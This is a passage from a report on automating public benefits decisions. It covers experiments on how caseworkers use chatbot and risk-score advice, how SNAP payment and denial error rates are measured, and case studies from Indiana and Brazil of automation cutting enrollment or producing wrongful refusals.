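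Knowledge of the rules then moves to the people who maintain the software. When a deduction changes, a policy officer writes instructions for a programmer, and Ortiz receives a notice that the system has been updated. If a result looks wrong, Ortiz has to ask the technical team whether the law has changed or the code is faulty. Chile's pension officials still knew the published rules but relied on one technician for the program. Even the technical team may not know all the rules. Zouridis and colleagues found Dutch systems whose rules the IT experts could no longer isolate.

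Finally, the agency ends manual review, stops printing the worksheets and cuts the posts of the people who used them. It may also make the software compulsory. According to Saxena and Guha, Allegheny County's screening tool was voluntary at first, but the county required it after too few staff used it. Once a benefits office ends manual review, caseworkers no longer practise it regularly, so bringing it back becomes harder every year. By then, a caseworker who says she prefers the software has no manual process to compare it with.

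The steps can happen in a different order. A budget cut can end manual review while every caseworker still knows how to do it. An agency can also halt the process, for instance by having each caseworker decide a few claims a month from the documents alone and then comparing the answers with the software's. Staff would stay in practice, and the agency would learn about mistakes by both caseworkers and the software.

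### How much evidence there is of lost skill

Each of these steps is plausible, and there are examples of several. Direct evidence that benefits caseworkers have become worse at assessing claims by hand is much harder to find. A researcher would have to test caseworkers on the same paper files before automation and some years after it, or compare similar offices that automated at different times, and in either case mark the answers against the law. The field studies in Peru, Ontario and Wisconsin did not do this.

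Much of the writing on the subject is theoretical. Normann Andersen and co-authors, for example, warn of "digital sclerosis", a stiffening of government in which staff lose discretion and contribute fewer ideas for improvement. Their article sets out warning signs but does not measure anyone's ability. Losing discretion is also different from losing skill, because a caseworker may know exactly how to decide a claim but lack the authority to do it.

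Raso's study partly suggests the opposite. Ontario's caseworkers had to understand the law and their clients' circumstances to get the software to produce the decisions they wanted. They had also learned a good deal about the software, so their skill had changed and in some ways grown. But presumably many of them had learned the rules before the new software arrived, and it is unclear whether people who started afterwards could get the same results from it.

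Turnover makes the question even harder to answer. A program director in Wisconsin complained that the only people available to hire were new social work graduates, who struggled to ask the right questions on home visits. An observer who met only these recruits might blame the agency's software for a lack of skill that comes from low pay or stressful work.

Some of the skills caseworkers lose, such as quick long division, would benefit few claimants. The ability to notice a wrong result matters more, and caseworkers might keep it even after forgetting how to work out the right one. Experiments can test for this ability by giving caseworkers wrong advice and seeing who follows it.

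## Experiments on how caseworkers use automated advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles advice that included planted errors. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programs but do not decide claims. Still, if one of them wrongly tells someone like Denise Harmon that she earns too much, she may never apply and so go without her benefit, and the state will have no refusal on record.

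### Forty-five SNAP questions

The researchers searched federal quality control data for common mistakes by state agencies, such as misapplied deductions. They used the language model GPT-4 to draft multiple-choice questions about these mistakes, then asked experienced SNAP auditors to revise the drafts and confirm the answers. Each question came with a card describing a client. On one card, the client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which the rules allow only for people who are 60 or over or have a disability.

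Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 questions online. The researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools, and randomly assigned 31 of them to work without any help. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with each question, which appeared gradually, as if being typed. The researchers had generated the suggestions beforehand with language models and selected the most helpful correct ones and the most plausible wrong ones. This let them vary the number of wrong suggestions from 0 to 21, so the simulated chatbots ranged from 53 to 100 percent accurate.

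Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right. The researchers wanted difficult questions, and guessing would have produced 20 to 25 percent. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised the average to 57 percent. Caseworkers averaged 73 percent with chatbots that were 80 to 93 percent accurate, and 76 percent with those that were 96 to 100 percent accurate.

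The average doesn't show how much harm individual wrong suggestions do. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot and others saw a right one or none. Caseworkers got 38 percent of these questions right on their own, 73 percent with a right suggestion and 18.5 percent with a wrong one. On the easiest of these questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy to 30 percent, from 75 percent without a suggestion.

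The experiment did not compare automated advice with human advice, so its result is not clear evidence of automation bias. A confident wrong answer from a senior colleague might have misled just as many people.

Suggestions did not save time. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 seconds without, even though they didn't have to type questions to the chatbot. Speed is one of the main reasons caseworkers give for liking automation, and it may well be a good reason when software copies data or does sums. But advice takes time to use, because caseworkers still have to read it and decide whether to believe it.

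Afterwards, the caseworkers who had seen suggestions estimated how accurate the chatbot had been. Their estimates were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (r = 0.04). With 94 people, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. None of the 94 rated the suggestions "not at all helpful", although 26 had used a chatbot that was wrong on at least 12 of the 45 questions. About two-thirds were very or extremely interested in using such a chatbot.

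These caseworkers would therefore have given an interviewer much the same praise for the tool whether it was good or bad. Chile's pension officials may have had better grounds for the trust they expressed in their software, because they had years of experience with it and regular audits to rely on.

### Good advice that caseworkers ignored

Caseworkers also failed to use much of the correct advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Caseworkers became more accurate as the chatbot did, but their accuracy began to fall behind the chatbot's once it was right about 80 percent of the time, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

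Suppose a chatbot is right on 85 of 100 questions like the 35 above. The question-level figures suggest that caseworkers would still get about 23 of those 85 wrong, despite seeing the correct answer. They would get about 12 of the other 15 wrong, but they would have missed about 9 of those without any advice. Wrong suggestions would therefore add about 3 mistakes, compared with 23 from ignoring correct suggestions.

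This supports the researchers' view that unused good advice is the larger problem as chatbots improve. The 3 extra mistakes still deserve attention because an agency causes them by introducing a chatbot, while most of the 23 would have happened without one.

Caseworkers both followed wrong advice and ignored right advice, probably because they could not tell the two apart. They reported following about 70 percent of suggestions. How often they agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its quality or as the test went on. Those who had agreed more often in the past tended to keep agreeing, so agreement seems to have been more a habit than a judgement about each answer.

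Following the chatbot's advice helped caseworkers in this experiment. The best predictor of a caseworker's score was how accurate she believed the chatbot to be, while years of experience made little difference. Even the worst chatbot was right slightly more often than the average caseworker working alone, so anyone who copied its answers would have done at least as well as the average. Copying would hurt a caseworker who knew the rules better than her chatbot did.

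Warning caseworkers to be more skeptical would therefore be a poor remedy, because it might save some of them from wrong suggestions but would also lead them to reject more right ones. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having the chatbot quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can check its answer, and they are testing whether this improves accuracy. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, already shows such quotations. The simulated one did not, so caseworkers may do better with the real one if they have time to read the quotations.

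### How often advice has to be right

Whether a tool helps depends on how good caseworkers are without it. Let c be a caseworker's accuracy with no advice, r her accuracy when the advice is right, and w her accuracy when it is wrong. If the advice is right a proportion p of the time, her overall accuracy will be

p × r + (1 − p) × w

This is higher than c when p is greater than the break-even point, (c − w) / (r − w). The table applies this to the 35 questions. The break-even points are not in the paper and are calculated here from its figures.

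| Questions | No advice (c) | Right advice (r) | Wrong advice (w) | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, caseworkers gain little from right advice and can lose a lot from wrong advice, so the chatbot has to be right more than four times in five to avoid doing harm. On hard questions, almost any advice helps.

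A tool can raise average accuracy while making caseworkers worse at the questions they used to handle well. In a hypothetical office, 80 of every 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard, and a chatbot is right 75 percent of the time on both. Using the chatbot raises caseworkers' overall accuracy from about 64 to 68 percent, but their accuracy on easy questions falls from 75 to about 71 percent, so clients with simple cases are worse off. Restricting the chatbot to hard questions would avoid that loss and raise overall accuracy more, by about 6 points.

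The figures are rough because the calculation uses only four easy questions. The researchers also labelled questions easy or hard according to how the 31 unaided caseworkers had done on them. About 16 of those caseworkers answered a typical question, so some questions probably ended up in the easy group because a few people guessed well, which would make 75 percent too high. If the true figure were 70 percent, the break-even point would drop to 72 percent.

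The break-even point of 17 percent for hard questions is probably too low for a real office. Because they could not look anything up, unaided caseworkers got 22 percent of these questions right, about what guessing would produce. At work, 45 percent of the participants used Google more than once a day, and most consulted policy manuals at least occasionally. If looking things up raised their unaided accuracy to 50 percent and changed nothing else, the break-even point would rise to 68 percent.

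The calculation also assumes that caseworkers respond to a suggestion in the same way however good the chatbot is overall. That fits the experiment's results, but caseworkers whose chatbot made an embarrassing mistake in front of a client might stop following its suggestions.

### How accurate the newest models are

Nava's chatbot, which ran on models such as GPT-4o, answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored 76 percent when the researchers asked the same questions without the five answer options, partly because some of its answers focused on minor details. The lower figure is the better guide to its accuracy in practice, because caseworkers' real questions do not come with answer options.

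Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests newer models on questions that SNAP claimants might ask. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 76.9 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6 percent. The model under test can search the web, and a second model plays the claimant and answers follow-up questions. A third model then grades the conversation against about seven points per question that policy experts expect a good answer to cover.

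These scores cannot be compared with the break-even points, because they measure the share of expected points a model covered, not the share of questions it answered correctly. A model that correctly tells a claimant when her unused benefits will expire, but omits that the state must notify her first, loses a point without misleading her. A model could also cover six of seven points and still get her eligibility wrong. The grading is also imperfect. When Vals AI compared the grader with human experts on 124 points, they agreed on 100, and the grader was too strict about twice as often as it was too lenient.

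In the benchmark's original study in June 2026, the models' average score rose from 28 percent to 53 percent when they could ask follow-up questions, but only to 33 percent when they could search the web but not ask questions. A caseworker who types one line and takes the first reply will probably get much worse advice than a colleague who lets the model ask about the household. On income, the topic with the most benchmark questions, the models averaged 55 percent even when they could both search and ask questions.

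Officials who decide claims may soon face the same choice. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on government technology, announced that it and Anthropic were designing and piloting tools based on Claude for government caseworkers, starting with SNAP. These officials will find more questions easy than nonprofit staff do, because they have more training in SNAP, while nonprofit staff may have to cover a dozen programs. Suppose an official answers 90 percent of routine questions correctly alone, 95 percent with correct advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. The tool would have to be right about 89 percent of the time on those questions just for her to do as well with it as she does alone.

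### Dutch officials who overruled a score

Other experiments have found people much more willing to overrule a computer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) describe three from the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. The first two involved 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. The task concerned school staffing rather than benefits. Participants imagined sitting on a school board, which in the Netherlands can include ordinary citizens, and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job.

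Participants had a short written evaluation of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The score was supposedly 95 percent accurate. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced it, and the other half read that human consultants had. The researchers made sure that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

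Most of them went with the written evaluation. This is how many followed the score instead:

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted it as automation bias if people followed the algorithm's advice more than the consultants' advice. In the two studies of citizens, the differences were small and could have been due to chance. The civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm than the consultants' advice.

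This is good evidence that officials won't accept just anything a computer produces, but it doesn't show whether they were right to overrule it, because the task had no correct answer. If the score really was 95 percent accurate, participants who ignored it in favor of two lines from a personnel officer may have made the same mistake as the Los Angeles caseworkers who rejected good suggestions.

The studies also tested for "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and overruling it when it does not. In a benefits office, a caseworker might dismiss a fraud warning about a claimant who reminds her of her neighbors but accept the same warning about someone with a foreign name. The office would then be discriminating even if the software treated both claimants identically, and an auditor who examined only the software would miss it.

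To test this, the researchers sometimes gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. In the second study, 12.3 percent of participants of Dutch descent followed the score and dropped her, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a typical Dutch surname. The difference is barely statistically significant if one tests only for an effect in the predicted direction, as the researchers had planned, and not significant otherwise.

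The pattern was no stronger when people thought the score came from an algorithm. The gap between the two surnames was only 1 percentage point in that group, compared with almost 7 points among those who thought the score came from consultants, though the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. The study suggests that prejudice can affect how people use advice of any kind, and that switching to a computer does not clearly make this better or worse.

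Civil servants did the opposite, dropping the teacher called El Amrani in 5.0 percent of cases and the teacher with a Dutch surname in 8.3 percent. They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused families, many with foreign roots, of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm that took nationality into account had helped select the families. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when the researchers asked for an example of government use of algorithms.

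Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. In support of this, civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less willing to follow one. But the participants belonged to a survey panel with links to the government, and they may simply have avoided the answer they knew would look bad. Without an earlier survey of the same people, the study cannot distinguish a lasting lesson from a temporary reaction or a wish to make a good impression.

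### Child protection teams with and without a score

Both of these experiments used invented cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with real cases in a large Colorado county, where child protection staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning. One member read out the report, others looked up the family's history, and the team had to agree on whether to send an investigator. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score was a statistical estimate of the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the new report into account.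 Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Teams investigated about the same share of children with high scores as with low ones, and having the score available hardly changed this. The total number of investigations did not rise either. Children with higher scores did go on to have more hospital visits of the kind associated with maltreatment, but teams may have had good reasons for not investigating more of them. Many already had an open case or a recent investigation, and a long family history is no ground for investigating if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

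Children did better when the teams had the score. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and emergencies, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to 13.

Nobody acted on the score directly, but Grimon and Mills found from meeting notes that the teams' discussions changed when it was available, which may explain how it helped. Teams seemed to pay more attention to information the score lacked, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. Because the score quickly summarized the family's history, they may have spent less effort searching through that history and more on the new allegation. This explanation can't be proved from the notes, but it fits the finding that the gains were greatest in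 complicated cases.

The improvement in health is less certain than the finding that teams kept their own judgement. The result for the index only just passed the usual statistical test, and the result for injuries narrowly missed it. The researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. They found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, though the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals. The trial was also part of a research program co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool. However, children whose scores failed to load because of a technical problem fared about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement.

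The trial also offers evidence on selective adherence. Among children with low predicted risk, teams investigated Black children far more often than others when they didn't have the score, but at similar rates when they did. A low score may have led some teams to question an assumption they would otherwise have acted on. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so other studies need to confirm the finding.

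*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Supervisors there seem to have acted on the highest scores, whereas the Colorado teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often.

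Both trials found benefits, so how often officials follow a score is a poor measure of whether it helps. An agency that punished staff for departing from the score might not have seen the gains found in Colorado. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate the comparison because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide without staff.

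### Why the results differ

The Los Angeles caseworkers were often misled, while the Dutch officials and the Colorado teams mostly kept to their own view. The most likely reason is that the Dutch and Colorado participants had other information to compare with the advice, as did the call screeners who resisted miscalculated scores. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation beside the score, and the Colorado teams had a report that the algorithm had never processed. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules, so those who did not remember whether a deduction applied had nothing to check a plausible explanation against.

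The form of the advice probably mattered too. A chatbot's suggestion is a complete answer with reasons, so a caseworker can finish the task by accepting it. A team given a score of 14 out of 20 still has to think about the case to decide whether to investigate the family. Most automated eligibility systems are closer to the chatbot. When Harmon's screen shows "Failed", for example, the caseworker can finish the case by clicking "Accept".

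Training and group decision-making may also have helped in Colorado. Before the trial, social workers practiced on examples in which the score didn't match the right decision, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required them to investigate. They also knew what information the score left out. Benefits caseworkers usually decide alone, but these social workers decided as a group, so one person's doubts could stop the others from accepting a score too quickly.

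The studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. Gosciak and colleagues counted correct answers, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in an algorithm with trust in consultants, and Grimon and Mills followed children's health. The Los Angeles caseworkers might well have believed a human expert as readily as they believed the chatbot, and the Dutch officials might well have made many mistakes on a test with right answers.

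None of these experiments tested officials who decide benefit claims. Gosciak and colleagues' experiment comes closest because it used SNAP rules, but its caseworkers only help with applications. Evidence from employment offices would also be useful, because counsellors there use statistical predictions every day. Estonia's job counsellors nearly always agreed with their tool's scores, but no errors had been planted in the scores, so the agreement could reflect either good scores or uncritical counsellors.

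### What a test without a caseload misses

A caseworker taking an online test has no queue, no supervisor counting closed files and no claimant waiting for rent money, so she loses nothing by disagreeing with the chatbot. In a real office, she may have to write a justification or ask for approval to override the system, while accepting its result takes one click. Caseworkers therefore probably defer to automated advice more often at work than in experiments.

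Other differences have the opposite effect. In the office, a caseworker can open the manual, ask a colleague or phone the claimant. She may also take more care with a real family than with an invented one. In the Los Angeles study, 37 percent of participants failed a question checking whether they were reading closely. The researchers kept them in the main results, partly because caseworkers also have many demands on their attention at work. Results were broadly similar among participants who passed the check.

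Short tests also cannot measure the effects of years of use. In the Los Angeles experiment, a caseworker with one of the least accurate chatbots saw a wrong suggestion on almost half the questions. A good rules engine makes mistakes far less often, so staff may stop looking for them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the classic studies of automation bias come from fields such as aviation, where people were used to reliable equipment. Participants in their own study had little experience with algorithms, and the two researchers warn that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that work well.

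The Colorado trial avoided many of these problems because it took place during real work and lasted 17 months. But its researchers could not deliberately show teams wrong scores without putting children at risk, so the trial cannot show how often the teams would have caught a mistake.

A benefits agency could combine the two approaches more safely. It could take old claims for which auditors have established the correct outcome, change the names, and put them in caseworkers' ordinary queues, some with a wrong result from the software. Staff would know that test files existed but not which ones they were, and the agency would block any notices from going out. By also sending copies of the same files without a result, it could measure c, r and w for its own staff, under its own deadlines. Repeating the test each year would show whether staff were still catching the errors.

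## Administrative records: error rates, speed and lost claims

US states audit a sample of real SNAP cases every month. The findings can help test whether software makes fewer mistakes than people reading files, as caseworkers in several countries told interviewers. But the best-known error rate from these audits covers only households that received benefits, so a state can lower it while wrongly refusing more people.

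### How auditors compute the payment error rate

Each state reviews about 1,000 SNAP households a year, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026). The reviewers can spend much longer on a case than the caseworker who decided it. They interview the household, contact other people who can confirm the facts, and work out what the benefit should have been in a particular month. A difference of more than $58 counts as an error, whether the household received too much or too little.

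The payment error rate is dollars overpaid plus dollars underpaid, as a share of all benefits issued. The forgotten earned-income deduction left Denise Harmon with $215 a month instead of $431, so her case would add $216 to the errors and $215 to the benefits issued. Overpaying another family by $216 would add another $216 to the errors instead of canceling out hers.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion. Most of the error is overpayment. In fiscal year 2023, states overpaid 10.03 percent of benefits and underpaid 1.64 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

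Caseworkers and software do not cause all of these errors. A household may not realize that it has to report a temporary rise in income, or a reviewer may see a document that did not exist when the caseworker decided the claim. The error rate also does not measure fraud, which states investigate separately.

The trend over time is also a poor test of automation. The national error rate rose from 6.80 percent in fiscal year 2018 to 11.68 percent in 2023, as agencies automated more of the work. The Congressional Research Service links the increase to pandemic rule changes, the return to the old rules and staff shortages. Software may have limited the increase or contributed to it, depending on its quality.

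The audit files could support a better test, because reviewers record a cause for each error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) lists separate codes for arithmetic, data entry, computer programming and information that the household never reported. A researcher could check whether arithmetic errors became rarer after a state installed a new rules engine, and whether programming errors replaced them.

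### Counting the people who got nothing

When the screen wrongly shows "Failed" for Harmon, she receives nothing, and the payment error rate stays the same. States look for such mistakes in a second monthly sample, drawn from households whose benefits they denied, ended or suspended, which produces the case and procedural error rate. In fiscal year 2024, the national rate was 43.81 percent, and state rates ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

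These figures include correct refusals that the state handled badly, for example by sending an unclear notice or acting late. FRAC (2026), a group that campaigns against hunger, therefore overstates the problem by treating them as rates of wrongful denial. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 44.5 percent for fiscal year 2023. The decision was inaccurate in 17 percent of all cases, so in roughly six out of ten faulty cases the state reached the right decision but handled it badly.

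The 17 percent figure is the closest we have to a national rate of wrongful denials, and it is high. But it is the share of denials that were wrong, not the share of entitled applicants who were denied. If a state doubled both its correct and its incorrect denials, this rate would stay the same while the number of wrongful denials doubled.

It also leaves out some people who lose benefits for reasons they could not control. FRAC gives the example of an applicant who cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview. The state records a failure to complete the interview, and reviewers classify the refusal as proper. Harmon could call the office every day for a week and still have the refusal recorded as correct.

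### Two offices with the same applicants

An office can halve its payment error rate and still serve claimants worse, as this invented example shows. Two offices each receive 1,000 applications, all from people entitled to $200 a month. Half of the wrong payments are $100 too high and half are $100 too low, so all are large enough to count toward the error rate.

| | Manual office | Automated office |
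|---|---|---|
| Applicants paid | 950 | 850 |
| Benefits issued | $190,000 | $170,000 |
| Wrong payments | 76 | 34 |
| Dollars paid in error | $7,600 | $3,400 |
| **Payment error rate** | **4%** | **2%** |
| Applicants wrongly refused | 50 | 150 |
| **Benefits withheld by refusals** | **$10,000** | **$30,000** |

A caseworker in the automated office could truthfully say that the software makes fewer payment mistakes, because she would see 34 wrong payments where there used to be 76. She would notice the lost claims only if she reopened files that the office had closed as refusals.

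Adding the withheld benefits to the payment errors gives $17,600 for the manual office and $33,400 for the automated one, or 8.8 percent and 16.7 percent of the $200,000 the applicants were due. This measure is still fairly generous to the automated office, since it counts a $100 overpayment as equal to $100 withheld from a family that needs it for food.

The result in this example depends on the number of refusals. If the automated office kept its 2 percent error rate and wrongly refused no more than 69 people, it would do better than the manual office even on the combined measure. Real offices also receive applications from people who are not entitled, and correctly refusing more of them counts in the software's favor. Whether automation increases wrongful denials therefore has to be checked against the records of actual offices.

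### Indiana's lost recipients

Indiana provides the best evidence because it automated some counties before others. In 2007 IBM began processing welfare applications remotely, replacing much of the help that claimants had received from local caseworkers. The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in stages, and the other 33 never adopted it.

The staggered start matters because enrollment also depends on other things, such as recessions, which usually raise it everywhere. Researchers can compare the counties that had already switched with those that had not, and treat the difference as the effect of the switch, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Enrollment in an automated county could grow and still be lower than it would have been without the switch.

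Linked administrative records covering nearly 3 million recipients show that, one year after automation, enrollment was lower than it would otherwise have been by 15 percent in SNAP, 24 percent in cash assistance and 4 percent in Medicaid.

The differences between programs came largely from recertification, in which recipients have to prove again that they qualify. Enrollment fell most in the programs where recertifying was hardest for claimants. Poorer counties lost more recipients than richer ones, and counties that switched early lost more than those that switched later.

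The records also show that needier recipients were more likely to drop out, whereas among people trying to enroll, the less needy were more likely to be missing. Perhaps people who expect only a small benefit decide a difficult application is not worth the effort, while people in a crisis apply anyway but cannot keep up with the paperwork later.

Losing very poor recipients raises the average income of those who remain, while losing better-off applicants lowers it. An agency that looked only at average income might therefore see little change and conclude that the system had turned away a typical mix of people.

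Indiana later scrapped IBM's system, but Medicaid enrollment stayed lower for a long time. Restoring manual review does not immediately undo the damage, because people who have lost a benefit may not hear that applying has become easier, or may not want to try again.

Indiana automated the work, moved it away from local offices and gave it to a private company at the same time, so the records cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of losing a familiar caseworker. Some of the people who left the program may not have been entitled to benefits. But better screening is unlikely to explain most of the fall in enrollment, because the people who dropped out were the needier recipients.

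None of this would have been obvious to an official processing applications, because someone who fails to renew creates no further work for the office. A caseworker might well experience a 15 percent fall in enrollment as a lighter caseload.

### Fast refusals in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) pays pensions, maternity pay and other benefits to about 37 million people. It receives more than 700,000 new applications a month and began automating decisions in 2017 to cut long queues. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) analyzes the results using audits by two government bodies. The software compares an application with a national register of jobs, contributions and benefits, then grants the claim, refuses it or passes it to an official.

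The share of applications decided by software rose from 2 percent of 378,000 in January 2021 to 45 percent of 405,000 in December 2022. Another passage of the article puts the 2022 share at 17 percent, so the exact level is uncertain. In one of the best results, INSS reported granting a death pension in 12 hours. A widow whose husband's records are complete would gain little from waiting for an official to read them.

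The software also refused more than 800,000 applications in 2022, over 300 percent more than the year before. Refusals made up about 60 percent of its 1,325,387 decisions that year. Many of these refusals may have been correct because the applicants lacked the required contributions, but the auditors found at least one rule that probably produced wrongful denials on a large scale.

The online form for urban maternity pay asked applicants whether they had taken leave from work, and the software automatically refused anyone who answered "no". According to the auditors, applicants could think the question meant leaving work permanently, a misunderstanding that an official could have corrected in a sentence. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, when the software issued 51,883 of them. The other 8,496 were not far above the 2021 total, so nearly all the increase came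 from automatic decisions.

The software also relied on a poor register. An audit in 2021 found that the records of more than 24 million people were incomplete, invalid or inconsistent. Wages could be wrong, the end date of a job could be missing, or one worker could have two identities. Someone affected might be refused a pension or granted a smaller one than she was due. The underpayment is harder to notice because she receives an approval letter.

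Appeal rates are a poor measure of how many refusals were wrong. The published figures imply that claimants appealed against about 6 percent of automatic refusals and about 7 percent of refusals by officials. Nicolás and Sampaio report that refused claimants often did not receive the register data behind the decision, which makes it difficult to know whether an appeal is worthwhile. INSS therefore could not safely take the lower appeal rate as a sign that the software's refusals were no worse.

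In one case that reached the national media, the system refused a retirement application after six minutes. A refusal like this improves an agency's average decision time, even if the claimant spends months fighting it. For example, an office that used to pay every claimant after 30 days might adopt software that pays 80 out of 100 after 5 days and wrongly refuses the other 20 after one day. If those 20 appeal and receive their money on day 91, the average time to a first decision falls to 4.2 days, but the average wait for money falls only to 22.2 days, and 20 people wait three times as long as before.

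That average is still an improvement, and 80 people are much better off. An agency should report both figures and the longest waits. Chile's five-day target also left out much of the wait.

INSS staff were more critical than the officials in Chile. A union in São Paulo argued that software was no substitute for a technician, who could adjust an application to get the claimant the most benefit. It also said INSS needed at least 30,000 staff instead of about 19,500. The union had an obvious interest in protecting jobs, but the maternity refusals support its argument that some claims need a human explanation.

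Staff could also request changes to the software through an internal form, and had sent in 348 requests by the end of 2022. The one civil servant responsible for assessing them did not do so regularly. The auditors found no system for tracking whether INSS had fixed the problems.

The audits did not re-decide a sample of refused claims, so they cannot show how often claims were wrongly denied. INSS did not respond to Nicolás and Sampaio's requests for interviews and refused their formal request for details of the software, citing security.

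### Work that passes to claimants

Software can save an office time by doing a task more efficiently or by shifting it to the claimant. The office's records may look the same in both cases.

The wage database still lists the weekend job that Harmon gave up. In an office that decides claims by hand, a caseworker might phone the employer and clear this up in ten minutes. An automated system might instead send Harmon a notice asking for proof that the job has ended. She then has to spend an afternoon getting a letter from a former manager, photographing it and uploading it before a deadline. The state's accounts include the ten minutes saved by the office but not the time Harmon spent.

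Nicolás and Sampaio describe this shift in Brazil, where claimants had to correct records and supply missing documents, work that civil servants had previously handled. People could apply only through the website or an app, although a free telephone line offered explanations. In 2022, 86 percent of Brazilians used the internet, compared with 77 percent of those earning no more than the minimum wage. Only 19 percent of people over 60 had used online services for employment rights or social security in the past year, compared with 33 percent of all respondents.

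Automation can reduce claimants' work too. INSS's register spared many applicants from bringing documents to an office, and Dutch parents receive child benefit after checking an application that software has prepared. This works well for people with complete records, but those whose records contain mistakes may do more work than before. In Brazil, Nicolás and Sampaio expect this to be more common among low-paid workers who have had many different jobs.

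A claimant who does not finish the extra work may lose the benefit even if she is eligible. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarizes research by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East on about ten years of records from one US state. The state refused 35 percent of new SNAP applications because the household had not completed the process, almost as many as it approved. At recertification, it refused 32 percent for the same reason.

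Some of these households would have been ineligible, and others may have given up because they had found work. But people with no earnings were denied on procedural grounds at recertification just as often, although their low incomes meant they were very likely still eligible. The state also refused 65 percent of applications when work requirements were in force and 60 percent when it had waived them, and procedural denials accounted for the whole difference.

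The summary does not connect these refusals to automation, and an office with paper forms can lose people in the same way. The Indiana evidence makes that connection for one system, since enrollment there fell most where recertification was most troublesome. For other systems, an agency would need to compare procedural denials before and after it automated and contact some of the people who dropped out to find out whether they had still qualified.

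### Women's claims for unemployment benefits

Caseworkers can also keep entitled people from getting benefits, and automation may help when they do. In *At the Discretion of Rogue Agents*, Wenger and Wilkins (2009) studied US unemployment insurance as states automated claim filing. Women's outcomes improved, which they attributed to officials having less discretion and so less opportunity to treat women's claims unfavorably.

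This result matters because it concerns who receives benefits, which payment error rates don't measure. The Dutch student grants office gave women smaller grants, an older example of a problem that automation can correct.

The gains in unemployment insurance and the losses in Indiana are compatible, because standard rules can protect some claimants from an official's prejudice while a remote and confusing process can leave others without the help they need. An agency could try to provide both the protection and the help by automating the calculation and keeping staff available to assist with applications and renewals.

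### The cost-sharing law and the demand for AI tools

States have recently acquired a strong financial reason to reduce payment errors. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under a budget law passed in 2025, known as H.R. 1, a state with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must pay part of the cost itself. Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) sets out the schedule:

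| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
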